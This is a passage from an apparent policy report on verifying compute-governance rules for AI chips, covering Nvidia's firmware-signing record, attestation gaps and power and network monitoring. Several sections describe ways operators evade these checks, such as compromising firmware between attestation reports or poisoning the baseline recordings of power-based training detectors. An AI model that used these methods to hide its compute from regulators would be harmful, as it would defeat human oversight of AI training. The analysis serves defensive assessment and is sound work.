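The location of repair centers matters because a government can pressure staff within its borders to approve an unlock. A center abroad can still help with unlocks if it only collects the chip's signed challenge request and sends it to the maker, which keeps the key in its home country. If the center holds a key, the regulator should treat that country's government as holding it too.

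Refusing official service doesn't stop repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia AI GPUs that the United States had banned from sale to China. One firm was repairing up to 500 a month. Much of this work involves boards, fans and memory, so it probably doesn't need Nvidia's unlock keys.

### The cost of giving up service access

Removing deep debug access would mean scrapping some chips that engineers could have saved. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs worth $30,000 each and 5% fail in a year. Ordinary diagnostics resolve 400 of the 500 failures, and engineers with debug access could save half of the rest. Without that access, the operator would lose 50 more GPUs a year, worth $1.5 million, from a fleet worth $300 million. These figures are invented, but the loss stays modest as long as ordinary diagnostics handle most faults. Such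 diagnostics can already do a fair amount. For example, NVIDIA provides self-tests and root-of-trust logs for Hopper and Blackwell boards through the management controller.

Slower diagnosis may be the bigger drawback. If a design mistake slows a million GPUs by 5%, customers lose the equivalent of 50,000 GPUs until the maker finds it. But engineers need only a few faulty chips to investigate, and those chips don't have to go back into service. Caliptra already has a repair state from which a chip can't return to production.

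A reasonable compromise would be to ban unlocks at the operator's site but let the maker unlock returned chips at an inspected repair center. The maker would report each chip's identity before unlocking it, the regulator would remove that identity from its register, and an inspector would check that the chip ended up in the scrap state. The operator would still lose the 50 GPUs that an on-site unlock could have saved.

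## Weighing the record of Nvidia's signed firmware

Nvidia has published little about how its GPUs control debug access or block old firmware, but its signature checks have a long public record. Since 2014, owners of its gaming cards have had reasons to run firmware that Nvidia didn't approve, and some have spent years trying. Like a regulated operator who wants to cheat, they possess the hardware and want to defeat its protections.

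### Nouveau and the missing firmware

Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, written mostly by people outside the company. In a message titled *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Nvidia engineer Ritger (2014) told Nouveau's developers that parts of the new Maxwell chips would work only with firmware that Nvidia had signed. The restricted set was small, but Ritger expected it to grow and suspected the decision would be unpopular.

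This firmware runs on Falcons, small processors inside the GPU that handle jobs such as security and power management. The Linux kernel documentation page *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes three levels of trust for Falcon code. Code at the highest level can access almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature.

*nouveau*, a history of the driver by Red Hat engineer Airlie, dates the signed-firmware requirement to the second Maxwell generation. Nouveau's developers could no longer write their own firmware for these cards and had to wait for Nvidia's. Courbot submitted the signed files to Linux on February 23, 2016, in *Signed firmware for NVIDIA Maxwell 2 GPUs*. Phoronix's *That Was Fast* reports that the developers had waited most of two years and then had 3D games running within a day.

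Nvidia didn't release all the signed firmware that Nouveau needed. XDC's *Nouveau Status update* (2017), from a conference for open-source graphics developers, reported that graphics firmware for most of the next generation, Pascal, had arrived a year after launch. Power-management firmware was still missing, so Nouveau couldn't control the fans or raise the clock speed above the low setting at which a GPU starts. Most Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards are "stuck forever" at that speed under Nouveau (Ekstrand, 2025, *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*). Nouveau's *Accelerated Open Source driver for NVIDIA GPUs* also describes a change as unlikely.

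On Turing and later cards, Nouveau reaches full speed by loading Nvidia's own signed firmware. Nova, a newer open Linux driver, does the same. *gpu: nova-core: add Turing support* (Tabi, 2026), a set of changes from an Nvidia engineer, extended Nova to Turing cards in January 2026.

Skilled programmers therefore spent more than a decade without replacing the signed files, but this may be weaker evidence that the signature check is strong than it seems. A commenter in the forum thread *Red Hat Experimenting With "NVK" Nouveau Open-Source Vulkan Driver* wrote that hobbyists working on the Nintendo Switch had found ways around Nvidia's signing, and that Nouveau's maintainers refused their contributions. A forum comment is poor evidence, but if the commenter is right, the cards stayed slow partly because the maintainers chose not to use an exploit.

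### The mining limiter

Miners were buying graphics cards that gamers wanted, so in February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 gaming card with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This is the closest precedent in the record for a regulator, because a maker tried to stop owners from using a chip for one kind of work that they could profit from.

The limiter lasted less than a month before Nvidia itself released a driver, version 470.05, that did not include all of the limiting code. Notebookcheck reported mining speeds of 45–50 million hashes per second with this driver, compared with 25 million under the limiter. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using it.

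Nvidia withdrew the driver, saying it inadvertently included code for internal development. The damage was limited because the driver ran on Windows, whereas large miners preferred Linux. Some of the limiter's other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer.

Nvidia's fix applied only to new cards. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27 or later. Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned a fuse to require newer start-up firmware, which required the newer driver. Cards already sold still accepted driver 470.05, and Nvidia didn't label the new cards differently.

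A regulator should ask whether a maker signs its internal development builds with a key that customers' chips accept. If it does, one careless release can undo a restriction on every chip already sold. Separate keys for development hardware would prevent this.

Other companies then found their own ways around the limiter. Mining software had already recovered up to 70% of full speed when the mining company NiceHash announced a complete unlock for most of the affected cards in spring 2022. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* noted that NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably to keep Nvidia from blocking it. The unlock excluded two cards with a newer version of the limiter, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. NiceHash reached 90% of full speed on those, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and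 3080 12GB*.

Nvidia responded with driver 512.95, which restored the limiter for anyone who installed it, although Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter* called it "not foolproof". Nvidia dropped the limiter in October 2022. By then, a change to Ethereum had ended GPU mining of that currency, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* found that the driver that removed the limiter raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 to 103 million hashes per second in a test on a related currency.

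There is no public evidence that the third-party unlocks altered signed firmware. The unlocks came as ordinary mining software, and a new driver could reverse them, so they probably evaded the limiter's test for mining. A signature can ensure that the limiter is Nvidia's code, but not that the code recognizes mining correctly. A chip that limited AI training would need a similar test, and its owner would have a similar reason to disguise the training.

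### The 2022 breach

Nvidia discovered an intrusion into its network on February 23, 2022, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* (2022). Reuters' *Nvidia says employee, company information leaked online after cyber attack* (2022) reported a week later that the company had confirmed the leak of employee credentials and some proprietary information.

The attackers were Lapsus$, a loosely organized group that included teenagers. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) says they claimed to have stolen 1 terabyte and released about 150 gigabytes. They threatened to publish more unless Nvidia removed the mining limit. When that failed, they offered to sell a way around it for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The board could not establish whether anyone paid.

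The leak included two code-signing certificates, which other criminals used to make malware look like Nvidia software. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* reports that a leaked Nvidia certificate was later revoked.

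Windows used these certificates to verify that a driver came from Nvidia. A GPU checks its own firmware separately, and nothing public suggests that the thieves got the private keys for that check. The best evidence that they didn't is that people who modify gaming cards still couldn't sign altered firmware in 2023, when a leaked key would have been very useful to them. However, a thief who kept such a key secret would leave no public trace. The thieves also reportedly took hardware schematics and firmware, which could help someone search for flaws years later.

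The breach is better evidence of weak security in Nvidia's offices than in its chips, but a signature check is only as secure as the signing key. Some of the groups that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied paid employees of their targets for access, and an intelligence service could offer much more. A regulator should therefore inspect how the maker stores and uses its firmware-signing keys.

### Signed firmware on the wrong card

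In August 2023, hobbyists released two free tools for installing start-up firmware on Nvidia gaming cards. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023), the tools could install another model's unmodified firmware on cards as recent as the RTX 4090, and modified firmware on cards up to the RTX 20 series. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* repeated the news.

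The claim about modified firmware was probably wrong. The tools could store almost any file on a card, but the card's security processor still checked the file before using it. One of the developers didn't expect modified firmware to work, and the other said the security processor was still refusing some files. On an older Pascal card, changing the signed parts of the file made the driver reject the card. An earlier tool for RTX 20 cards had the same limit. TechPowerUp wrote at the time that owners could install firmware from other boards but not firmware they had modified.

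Swapping genuine files was still useful to owners who wanted faster or quieter cards. Board makers sell the same GPU with different power limits, and the firmware for each board carries a valid signature. The owner of a card with a low limit could therefore install the file from a board with a higher one. Some newer RTX 4090s, for example, were limited to 1.07 volts, and a swap restored the 1.1 volts of earlier cards. Nvidia had tried to discourage swaps by removing an option from its own installation program, but the unofficial tools still allowed them.

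The same weakness could undermine an export rule. Suppose a maker sells one data-center chip in a full version and a slower export version, and only the firmware enforces the difference. If the slower chip accepts the full version's firmware file, an operator can remove the limit with code the maker signed. An assessor should ask whether the signed part of the file names the product it is for, and whether the chip itself checks this.

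### Virtual GPUs and extra memory

Nvidia sells software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. The company reserves this feature for professional and data-center cards, although some gaming cards use the same chips. In 2021, a hobbyist project called vgpu_unlock made the feature work on gaming cards from the Maxwell, Pascal and Turing generations. The driver on the owner's computer checked whether a card qualified, so the project didn't need to alter signed firmware. The project did not support gaming cards from the next generation, Ampere.

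According to the Linux kernel documentation, the open Linux driver on Hopper and Blackwell reads the virtual-GPU mode setting from the GPU's security processor before loading the main firmware. This puts the setting closer to the root of trust. But the same interface can also change settings, so the protection depends on whose requests the security processor accepts.

Workshops in China have rebuilt gaming cards with more memory. The best-known example is an RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes instead of 24, which lets it hold larger AI models. The United States had restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China in 2023, and the modified card was sold openly by 2025. Nvidia's signature check covers firmware, not the number of memory chips on the board.

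The card's firmware still has to recognize the added memory, and there seems to be no reliable public account of which firmware the workshops use. If it is a genuine Nvidia file written for another product, the workshops are combining swapped firmware with new hardware, but an altered file that passed the check would be the most serious failure in the record. A regulator could find out by buying a few of these cards and comparing their firmware with Nvidia's signed releases.

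### Counting the failures

| Case | What failed | Type of failure | Signature defeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 470.05 driver, 2021 | Nvidia's control over what it released | Signed code misused | No |
| Third-party mining unlocks, 2021–2022 | Probably the limiter's test for mining | Check outside the signed part, as far as anyone outside can tell | No evidence of it |
| Virtual-GPU unlocking, 2021 | The driver's test of the card model | Check outside the signed part | No |
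| Data breach, 2022 | Nvidia's network security | Secret leaked | No; the certificates were for Windows |
| Firmware swapping, 2023 | The match between file and board | Signed code misused | No |
| Enlarged memory, by 2025 | Control over the board's parts | Hardware changed around the check | Unclear |

None of the six is a confirmed defeat of the signature on a GPU's firmware. The count excludes the boot ROM flaw in the Tegra X1, which let unsigned code run on an Nvidia chip, but not on a graphics card. It also excludes the exploit mentioned in the forum comment, which would add one case for older Falcon processors if confirmed.

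Zero out of six still overstates the strength of the signature, because most of these people had no reason to attack it. Miners had an easier way to mine faster. Only Nouveau's developers and the hobbyists who wanted to edit start-up firmware needed to defeat the signature. Their lack of public success is decent evidence that the check resists skilled people with small budgets.

The count also matters less to a regulator than to Nvidia. In five of the six cases, all but the data theft, the people involved largely got what they wanted even though the signature apparently held. A regulator's rule could fail in the same ways while every chip ran genuine firmware.

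### How far the record applies to data-center chips

Newer data-center GPUs should be harder to attack than the cards in most of these cases, because NVIDIA kept adding protections up to Hopper. An assessor can therefore learn little about an H100 from an exploit for an old Falcon. The older cards' good record doesn't automatically carry over to Hopper either, since Hopper's security processor runs different code.

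The potential gains are also much larger. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter could earn about $5 a day. If the limiter cost a miner half of that, removing it was worth about $900 per card per year, or $9 million for 10,000 cards. The hypothetical operator discussed earlier stood to gain $200 million from the same number of chips, which could pay for a well-equipped laboratory and several years of work.

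A covert operator who broke a data-center GPU's signature check could also keep the break secret more easily than a mining company could. NiceHash hid its method but had to announce the unlock to get miners to use its software.

How much an assessor should learn from silence depends on who would have found the flaw. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering the silence, that someone has broken the check, and $d$ the probability that a break would have become public. After hearing nothing, the probability of a break is

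$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%. If hobbyists would have found and published the flaw 90% of the time, the absence of a published report lowers the probability to about 2%. If a covert operator would have found it and the news had only a 10% chance of getting out, the probability falls only to about 18%. These inputs are invented, but they show why the absence of reports is reassuring about gaming cards and is almost no evidence about a chip whose likely attackers keep secrets.

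A regulator could get better evidence by paying a laboratory to attack Nvidia's GPUs. Twenty GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $600,000, plus the laboratory's fees. The laboratory could report any flaw confidentially to the regulator and Nvidia. It should attack the signature itself and also try the routes that worked on gaming cards, including firmware from other products, withdrawn drivers and altered boards.

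## Finding where boot-time measurement stops

Even if nobody defeats Nvidia's signature check, it controls only which firmware a GPU starts. An operator can later break a rule about AI training by running ordinary programs on a GPU that started correctly. A regulator therefore has to decide how much it can infer from a good start-up report about what the GPU does in the hours and weeks that follow.

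### What a matching report proves

If a GPU's boot ROM is sound and nobody has stolen its keys, a report that passes every check lets the verifier conclude that the chip had started the reported firmware in the reported configuration by a certain moment. Most of the hashes in the report were recorded at the last start-up, even though the signature is new.

| Question | Does the report answer it? |
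|---|---|
| Which chip is this? | Yes |
| Which firmware did it start, and in which mode? | Yes, for the latest start |
| Does that firmware still behave as its maker intended? | No |
| Which programs has the GPU run since? | No |
| On what data, and with which model? | No |
| For how long? | No |
| Together with which other chips? | No, because each chip reports only on itself |

Nvidia's GPUs have protected storage for up to 64 measurements. Nvidia's engineers say they would ideally measure every register and all of the GPU's memory, but they consider this impractical because there is too much to measure and somebody would have to work out the correct value for all of it. Instead, they measure selected high-value registers and confirm that the GPU has finished setting up confidential computing mode.

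Reference values are a bigger limit than the number of slots, since a single 48-byte hash can cover any amount of memory. A firmware file has the same hash on every GPU, but the contents of a working GPU's memory change constantly, so their hash would never match one on a published list. Nvidia also chose which registers to measure in order to protect tenants, and may have left out a setting that matters only to a regulator. An assessor should ask which registers each slot covers.

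Some measurements record security events, errors and the user's policy choices. These have no single correct value, so a verifier can't simply compare them with Nvidia's list. They may still be useful to a regulator because they can change after start-up.

User programs and model weights are missing from the boot-time measurements because they reach the GPU too late. Gu and colleagues describe how Nvidia's driver copies a program's code into GPU memory when the application sets itself up, and how the application then sends its weights and data. In confidential computing mode, both steps happen after attestation. Even if they happened earlier, Nvidia couldn't publish reference values for programs that its customers write and change every day. A tenant doesn't need the GPU to report which program it is running, because the tenant loaded it, but a regulator has no other record.

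### A GPU that passes while compromised

In this example, the operator knows of a flaw in firmware that Nvidia has signed and still lists as correct.

| Time | What happens | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The GPU starts the firmware and sends a report | Match |
| 09:05 | The operator uses the flaw to take control of the running firmware | No check |
| 10:00 | The verifier sends a new random number, and the GPU signs the stored hashes again | Match |
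| 11:00 | The operator resets the GPU, which clears the attack from its memory | No check |
| 11:01 | The GPU starts the same firmware and sends another report | Match |

All three reports match, although the operator controlled the firmware for 115 of the 121 minutes.

Nvidia's hardware blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, but this doesn't rule out the attack at 09:05. An attacker can leave the code unchanged and make it run in the wrong order or act on false data. Hashing the code again at 10:00 would then give the same result as before.

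A new measurement would expose an attacker who had changed the measured code or registers, but only if the attacker didn't control whatever took the measurement. Compromised firmware could repeat the old hash. Nvidia also uses firmware to collect and sign the report, so if the attacker controls the processor that signs reports, the verifier can't rely on any of them until the next reset. If the attacker also copied the attestation key, a reset isn't enough, because the same firmware gets the same key when it restarts.

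A reset exposes the attack only if the attacker left something behind, such as altered firmware in flash memory or a changed setting that the measurements cover. Otherwise the reset destroys the evidence, and the operator can repeat the attack afterwards. A verifier who suspects an attack should request a report before any reset, in case the attack triggered one of the security events that the GPU records.

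### Whether signed firmware is predictable

A defender of boot reports could reply that the example depends on a flaw. They could argue that without one, firmware that nobody can change will keep running as its maker wrote it, so a report from 09:00 is also good evidence of how the firmware behaves at 10:00.

This is correct for rules that the firmware enforces. Suppose a GPU's firmware refused to exchange data with more than seven other GPUs. A matching report would show that the limit applied until the next reset, whatever programs the operator ran. But today's firmware is designed to run almost any program the driver sends it. Knowing that the firmware works as intended doesn't help a regulator find out whether a program was training a model.

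The reply also depends on the firmware having no exploitable flaw, and flaws in Nvidia's GPU software are common. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14 flaws in the company's May 2026 driver bulletin, the worst rated 8.8 out of 10. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists Tesla, a brand Nvidia has used for data-center GPUs, among the affected products. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October covers at least six flaws, and a UAE Cyber Security Council advisory on that month's updates includes another, rated 8.2. Nvidia issued 326 vulnerability records across all its products in one 180-day period, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

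These totals are a poor measure of the risk to a regulator, because many of the flaws are in drivers and virtual-GPU software on the server, which the operator already controls. The totals don't separate out the flaws that matter here, which would give the operator control of the GPU's own firmware or of a tenant's protected virtual machine. The GPU's main firmware comes with the driver, so an assessor should ask Nvidia how many of its driver updates also fixed firmware flaws.

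Even a low rate of discovery implies that some flaws remain undiscovered. On average, the number of undiscovered flaws equals the number found per year multiplied by the years each one went unnoticed. In a hypothetical case where researchers find one serious firmware flaw a year and each has existed for two years, the firmware contains about two unknown flaws at any time. Owners may also hesitate to install fixes. In the Nvidia forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company with GPUs on a financial customer's closed network asked whether it had to install the May 2026 fix.

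### Asking for reports more often

The cheapest remedy, as for old firmware that an operator runs between reports, is to ask more often and at unpredictable times. If requests arrive at random, on average once every $T$ hours, the chance that at least one falls within a period of $L$ hours is

$$p = 1 - e^{-L/T}.$$

With one request an hour on average, an operator who ran old firmware for ten minutes would have a 15% chance of being caught, and one who ran it for 24 hours would almost certainly be caught.

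In confidential computing mode, the verifier may also be able to cover the time between reports. A GPU that loses its encrypted session with the driver has to reset before it can open another, so an unbroken session is evidence that the GPU hasn't restarted with different firmware. But the driver is at the other end of the session, so a regulator would have to trust the virtual machine the driver runs in.

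Requesting reports more often, even every second, doesn't help against the attack at 09:05, because the GPU would sign the same stored hashes each time.

### Recording what programs do

Run-time measurement collects evidence while a program is running. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a project mostly by Nvidia researchers, describes existing GPU attestation as static and limited to load time. The WarpGuard system first maps the permitted routes through a program's code. It then records the route each run takes and raises an alarm if the program makes a jump that isn't on the map.

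A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one separately would produce too much data. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction. WarpGuard therefore records one entry per warp, which reduces the data by a factor of up to 32. When the researchers reproduced a known attack that redirected a GPU program, WarpGuard detected it.

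WarpGuard was tested on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. The table shows how many times slower programs ran.

| What WarpGuard recorded on the GPU | Eight AI inference programs | SPECaccel, a set of scientific benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to each function | 1.9–6.9 times | 26.7 times on average |
| Entry to each small block of code | 15.5–120 times | 39.3 times on average |

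If the lowest of these figures applied in a data center, 10,000 GPUs would do the work of about 5,300. Confidential computing mode adds far less overhead. Most of WarpGuard's slowdown came from the general-purpose tools it used to insert recording code. Tracing hardware in ordinary processors can do a similar job with less than 5% overhead, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent in Nvidia's GPUs. A future GPU with such hardware might make run-time measurement practical.

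WarpGuard would still need a different design to work against an operator. It protects a robot from outside hackers, so it trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, which a data-center operator controls. It also checks user programs rather than the GPU's firmware, so it wouldn't detect the attack at 09:05. And it can't map code that AI frameworks such as PyTorch generate while running.

Performance counters are another source of run-time evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites WAVE, a system that used 24 counters to identify inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. Reading the counters for each GPU program added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Simpler readings, such as how busy the GPU is, add almost no overhead, but the operator controls the hardware and software that produce them. Kimpson, Baker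 and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that trustworthy readings of this kind would need attested monitoring firmware that doesn't yet exist.

### Checking GPU code against the clock

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) is designed to verify GPU code without relying on any secret in the GPU. A trusted program on the server's main processor sends the GPU an unpredictable challenge. The GPU uses it to compute a checksum of the checking code, occupying all its cores and registers. If someone has altered the code, either the checksum is wrong or extra instructions delay it measurably. Once the GPU passes, the checking code hashes the user's program and starts it.

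On an Nvidia A100, the check took an average of 0.4941 seconds. The researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which an honest GPU should exceed about once in 200 checks. When they added a single instruction that did nothing, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds. Computing the right answer took the server 21.6 seconds on an AMD processor and 102 seconds on an Intel one. In a matrix multiplication test, the user's program ran at practically its normal speed after the check.

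The result is impressive, but SAGE's assumptions don't suit a regulator. The verifier has to know the GPU's exact clock speed, because the extra instruction slowed the check by less than 1%. SAGE also depends on a trustworthy GPU driver and an Intel enclave, a kind of protection that TEE.fail later undermined. The reference version omitted self-modifying code, one of the planned defenses. Adding it left a quarter of the GPU's peak performance unused, and an attacker could use that spare capacity. SAGE checks the program before it starts, so it can miss a later hijacking.

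*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) makes the harsher assumption that neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. It describes tests whose timing changes when other work competes for the GPU's cores or memory. These tests could suggest that a GPU is busier than its operator claims, but they could not identify the program keeping it busy.

### Logging work in a protected virtual machine

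The server's main processor can supply some of what the GPU's report omits. When it starts a protected virtual machine, it measures the software loaded at launch. That software could include a small logging program that hashes every GPU program and model file before sending it to the GPU. By checking the processor's report on the virtual machine, the GPU's report and the logging program's signed log, a regulator could learn which program ran, on which model and for how long.

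Asad and Grunseid did not include attestation or virtual machine start-up when they measured the overhead of confidential computing. A detailed log would add to that overhead.

The processor measures the virtual machine at launch, so the same gap reappears there. An attacker who takes over the logging program at 09:05 can leave out entries, and the processor's report will still match at 10:00. Gu and colleagues warn that a compromised virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protections, and they cite a dozen studies of weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's versions of the technology. TEE.fail also makes logging less useful against an operator willing to attach equipment to the server's memory than against one limited to software attacks.

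A regulator could instead accept ordinary logs and check a sample. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes a scheme in which trusted machines rerun randomly chosen pieces of the recorded work. If 1% of the records were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Real checks would be less reliable, because randomness in the hardware can make honest work hard to reproduce exactly. Sampling also can't reveal work that the operator never recorded.

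### Measuring power from outside

Unrecorded work still uses electricity. A meter on the power supply doesn't depend on the GPU's firmware, so it could reveal activity after 09:05 even if every attestation report matched. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against operators trying to evade them. Later work has tested classifiers directly against such operators.

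Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and fitted the detection software only to recordings of permitted activity, in which the GPU ran a finished model or sat idle. The software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted activity, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

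The experiment used one GPU and one small model with 168 million parameters, and no operator adjusted its disguise in response to the detector. If the false-alarm rate held for 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine evidence from many GPUs before investigating.

The operator could also spoil the recordings of permitted work. Adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training, without causing extra false alarms. Kimpson recommends testing the detector with known training, but the detector would have passed that test despite this change. An inspector should therefore control the software on the GPU while the recordings are made.

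A single meter for a whole building may also work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating rhythm of training steps in simulated power readings. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. A full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. A test in a real data center would make these results much more convincing.

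Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An operator can run the declared work efficiently and spend the saved energy on hidden work. Ignoring changes in background power, Kimpson and colleagues give the most hidden work that the energy readings can't exclude, as a fraction of the machine's capacity, as

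$$\beta = h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

Here $h$ is the fraction of capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest energy use of a hidden one. Suppose the declared work uses half the machine's capacity, each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden operation uses 0.6. Then $\beta = 0.5 \times 0.4 / 0.6$, or about 0.33. The operator could use a third of the machine's capacity for hidden work without using more energy than an honest operator might.

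Measurements on A100 GPUs gave a worst case of 1.16. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared one. A schedule built to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41, equivalent to 4,100 GPUs in a fleet of 10,000. Giving the verifier extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the bound to 0.059, or 590 GPUs. A regulator could therefore use power readings to look for signs of training, but shouldn't use them alone to enforce a limit on total computation.

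### Watching the network

Large training runs need constant communication between GPUs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that this traffic could provide information about the whole computation. It also recommends combining independent sources of information, so that a cheater would have to falsify all of them. Network monitoring would complement boot reports because it could show which chips worked together.

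Ruiloba Portilla writes that inspectors could add network taps to existing hardware, but that the most powerful versions would require redesigned equipment close to the chips. There is too much data to store in full, so a tap would have to sample it or analyze it immediately. On Blackwell GPUs in confidential computing mode, a tap on the NVLink connections would capture encrypted data. It could still record how much data passed between which GPUs and when, which might be enough to tell whether the GPUs were training one model together or working separately.

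## Assessing the accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves

Nvidia sells GPUs to operators that it doesn't control, so a regulator can compare Nvidia's reports with the operator's. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI accelerators for their own data centers, so the same company may design the chip, sign its firmware, run the data center, hold the reference values and check the attestation reports.

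An operator of Nvidia GPUs who wants to run unapproved firmware has to defeat a signature check, but a cloud company that designs its own accelerators can sign the firmware itself. It can also approve its own debug unlocks and decide when to raise the minimum firmware version. A sound boot ROM still protects the company from thieves and dishonest employees. But if the company itself wants to cheat, the chip's security matters much less than what outsiders can see.

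### Titan on the board and Caliptra in the package

Google's accelerators are called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The machines around them use Titan, a security chip Google first designed in 2014, as their root of trust. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025), a Titan can protect a server's main processor, its management controller or an accelerator. Titan checks the component's start-up firmware in flash memory before letting the component start.

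Google's factory process for Titan is close to what a regulator would want. The chips enter a secure room with four cameras and no people inside. Each chip generates its own secret, burns it into fuses and exports a public key. Another Titan chip, called a Scribe, signs a record containing that key, and the record goes into Google's registry. The Scribe loses its signing key when the power goes off, so stealing one would achieve little. Google can later check any machine on its network against the registry.

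Google owns the registry, so a regulator would need its own copy of the public keys, preferably made as the chips leave the room. Even then, the keys would identify Titan chips rather than TPUs, so if Google moved a TPU to another board, the Titan's identity would stay with the original board.

An identity key inside the TPU's own package would solve this. Google assigns that role to Caliptra in its September 2024 description of Titanium, the wider hardware security architecture that includes Titan, and lists TPUs among the types of chip Caliptra serves. The description doesn't name a TPU generation that contains Caliptra.

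Google designed Titanium to resist three kinds of attacker: employees with physical access, employees with access to its software, and outsiders who break in. Google's own management isn't among them, so a regulator checking Google would be relying on defenses designed against other attackers.

### From a phone to a TPU

The best public account of TPU security concerns Private AI Compute, a service that processes sensitive data from phones with Google's Gemini models. Two documents describe it: Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), and an audit by the security company NCC Group, which Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, wrote for Google. A request travels like this:

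1. **Phone to front-end server.** The phone's software has a built-in public key. Google's key store holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that schedules work across Google's network.
2. **Token.** Borg Prime issues the token after checking an attestation report. The report has to show that the server is running the expected software in a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor.
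3. **Front-end server to orchestration server.** The two servers show each other their Borg Prime tokens and open an encrypted connection.
4. **Orchestration server to TPU.** The orchestration server chooses a TPU machine. That machine's attestation starts from a Titan chip and covers everything from the first mutable code to the operating system.
5. **Return.** Another server filters the answer for compliance with Google's policies before it goes back to the phone.

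The phone communicates only with the front-end server and never receives the TPU's evidence. Google calls this transitive trust, meaning the phone trusts one server, which trusts the next. At each step inside the data center, Google's systems compare the evidence with what the company calls internal reference values.

Google extended Titanium to TPU hardware with the sixth generation, Trillium. The resulting "hardened TPU platform" runs only attested workloads and doesn't let administrators open a command line. Google describes its protections as comparable to those of a protected virtual machine, which is a weaker claim than saying that TPUs have the same hardware barriers. In November 2026, AMD described a newer system, the TPU 8tx, as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). This suggests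 that the earlier platform depended more on locked-down software.

Private AI Compute provides only part of what a regulator would want to know. It runs finished models for phone users, so its evidence does not cover TPUs that are training the next Gemini. The ban on administrator access also stops an inspector from logging in to see what a machine is doing.

### What outsiders can check

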